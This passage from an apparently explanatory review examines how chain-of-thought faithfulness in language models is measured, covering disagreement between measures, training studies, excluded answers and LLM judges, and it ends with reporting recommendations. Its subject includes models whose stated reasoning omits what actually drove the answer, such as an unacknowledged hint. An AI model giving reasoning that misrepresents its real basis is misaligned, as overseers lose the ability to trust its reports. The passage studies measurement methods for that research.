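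*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also finds only weak agreement between measures. Its own measure tests whether internal features shared by the reasoning and the answer drive the answer. On logic questions with Llama-3.1-8B, this measure had a correlation of about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, and of 0.25 and 0.30 with two measures based on the model's internals. According to the paper, low correlations are expected because the measures test different things. If so, a fall in one measure isn't evidence that faithfulness as a whole has fallen.

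### Training for one measure and scoring on the others

Correlations between measures don't show what happens when training improves one of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to reproduce the highest-scoring chain or, with DPO, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

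The study compares contextual measures, which alter the text (the early-answering, filler, mistake and paraphrase tests), with a parametric measure, which alters the model's weights. For the parametric measure, the researchers make a copy of the model forget the knowledge in one reasoning step and check whether its direct answer changes. For example, if a model chooses a spa trip as good for health because rest is healthy, forgetting that rest is healthy should change its answer. The test doesn't completely remove the influence of knowledge, since the model might keep its answer if it knows a second reason for it.

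Contextual and parametric measures mostly improved together. Training for a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training for the parametric measure raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and in 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training for one contextual measure raised the other contextual measures less often, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA.

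The clearest conflict was between the inserted-mistake test and the paraphrase test. Training for sensitivity to mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The two tests reward opposite behaviour, so a model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its text improves on the mistake test but may get worse on the paraphrase test.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA after DPO. Higher scores are better in the first three columns, and scores closer to zero are better in the last. For the bottom row, the researchers combined the weight changes of two trained models.

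| Measure used in training | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early answering and filler, combined | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

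The combined model scored about three times as high as the original on early answering, but its paraphrase score was almost twice as far from zero. A study would therefore report a large gain in faithfulness if it used only early answering, but a loss if it used only paraphrasing. In the REMUL experiments, rewarding hint attribution similarly raised the hint-attribution score while the early-answering area and accuracy fell.

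Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every case, by an average of 7.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% with DPO. On LogiQA it rose in 17 of 30 cases, and the average change was close to zero. Accuracy and measured faithfulness can therefore rise together, even on tests that count unchanged answers as unfaithful. Sun and colleagues claim only that their experiments show how far the measures agree, not that the measures are valid.

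### Unreadable answers and missing explanations

A faithfulness score can also change because the scoring program can't parse some of the answers. Suppose the score is the percentage of answers that change when a model's reasoning is cut short, and 20 of 100 answers change. After fine-tuning, the model makes the same choices, but the program can't parse 15 of the 80 unchanged answers. If the program counts those 15 as changed, the score rises from 20% to 35%. If it drops them, the score is 20 out of 85, or about 24%.

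Researchers sometimes exclude models for this reason. Lanham and colleagues excluded their two smallest models from the addition tasks because these did not consistently give a whole number. Bentham and colleagues excluded two of their three model families from the same tasks, leaving only three sizes of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model was the most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums, but with so few sizes, the researchers could easily have missed a difference between the two-digit and three-digit results.

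Discarding explanations that break the required format creates a similar problem, as with Doi and colleagues' counterfactuals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are valid before training and 100 of those pass a faithfulness test. After training, 800 are valid and 320 of those pass. The pass rate among valid explanations has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the share of all 1,000 explanations that are valid and pass has risen from 10% to 32%. A study that gives only the first figure would report a loss.

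Some tests exclude certain cases by design. The forgetting test that Zaman and Srivastava use covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Their filler test leaves out empty or broken reasoning, which was common in Llama-3-8B after they added a hint. If fine-tuning changes how often the two answers match, or how often the reasoning is empty or broken, the scores before and after training cover different sets of questions.

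### Judgements by another model

To measure hint attribution, researchers usually use a program to decide whether the reasoning gives the hint as a cause of the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to 10,276 responses in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer. A search for set phrases classed 74.4% of the responses as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the responses without a matching phrase raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer rather than a passing mention, the figure was 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%.

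The disagreement depended on the hint. When the hint was someone's opinion, the phrase search and panel together counted 97.3% of responses as faithful, while Claude counted 53.9%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 for this hint. Nearly all the disputed responses mentioned the opinion, but Claude judged that they didn't rely on it. In the ranking of models, Qwen3.5-27B came first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young doesn't treat any of the three methods as correct, and recommends that studies report a range.

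Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Suppose a judge misjudges 20% of both faithful and unfaithful responses, and training raises the true share of faithful responses from 10% to 40%. The judge would report 26% before training and 44% afterwards, so a 30-point gain would look like 18 points. If training also changed how the model words its reasoning, the judge's error rate could change too, and the judge might report a gain or loss that did not happen.

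### What a study needs to report

A fall in one faithfulness score alongside a rise in accuracy is not enough to infer a trade-off. At a minimum, a study of reasoning faithfulness should report:

- accuracy with and without reasoning, before and after training, and how often the two answers match;
- faithfulness on a fixed set of questions that the model can't answer without reasoning either before or after training, where newly learned answers can't explain a loss;
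- at least one test that rewards a changed answer and one that rewards an unchanged answer, such as inserted mistakes and paraphrasing;
- the number of unreadable answers and excluded explanations, with the scores recalculated to count them as failures;
- how often any automatic judge agrees with human labels, separately for responses from before and after training;
- the same results for a control model trained for as long on its own unselected responses, with several random seeds for both models.

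A trade-off is a reasonable inference if accuracy rises, results on both kinds of test worsen for the fixed set of questions, and the control model shows no similar change.
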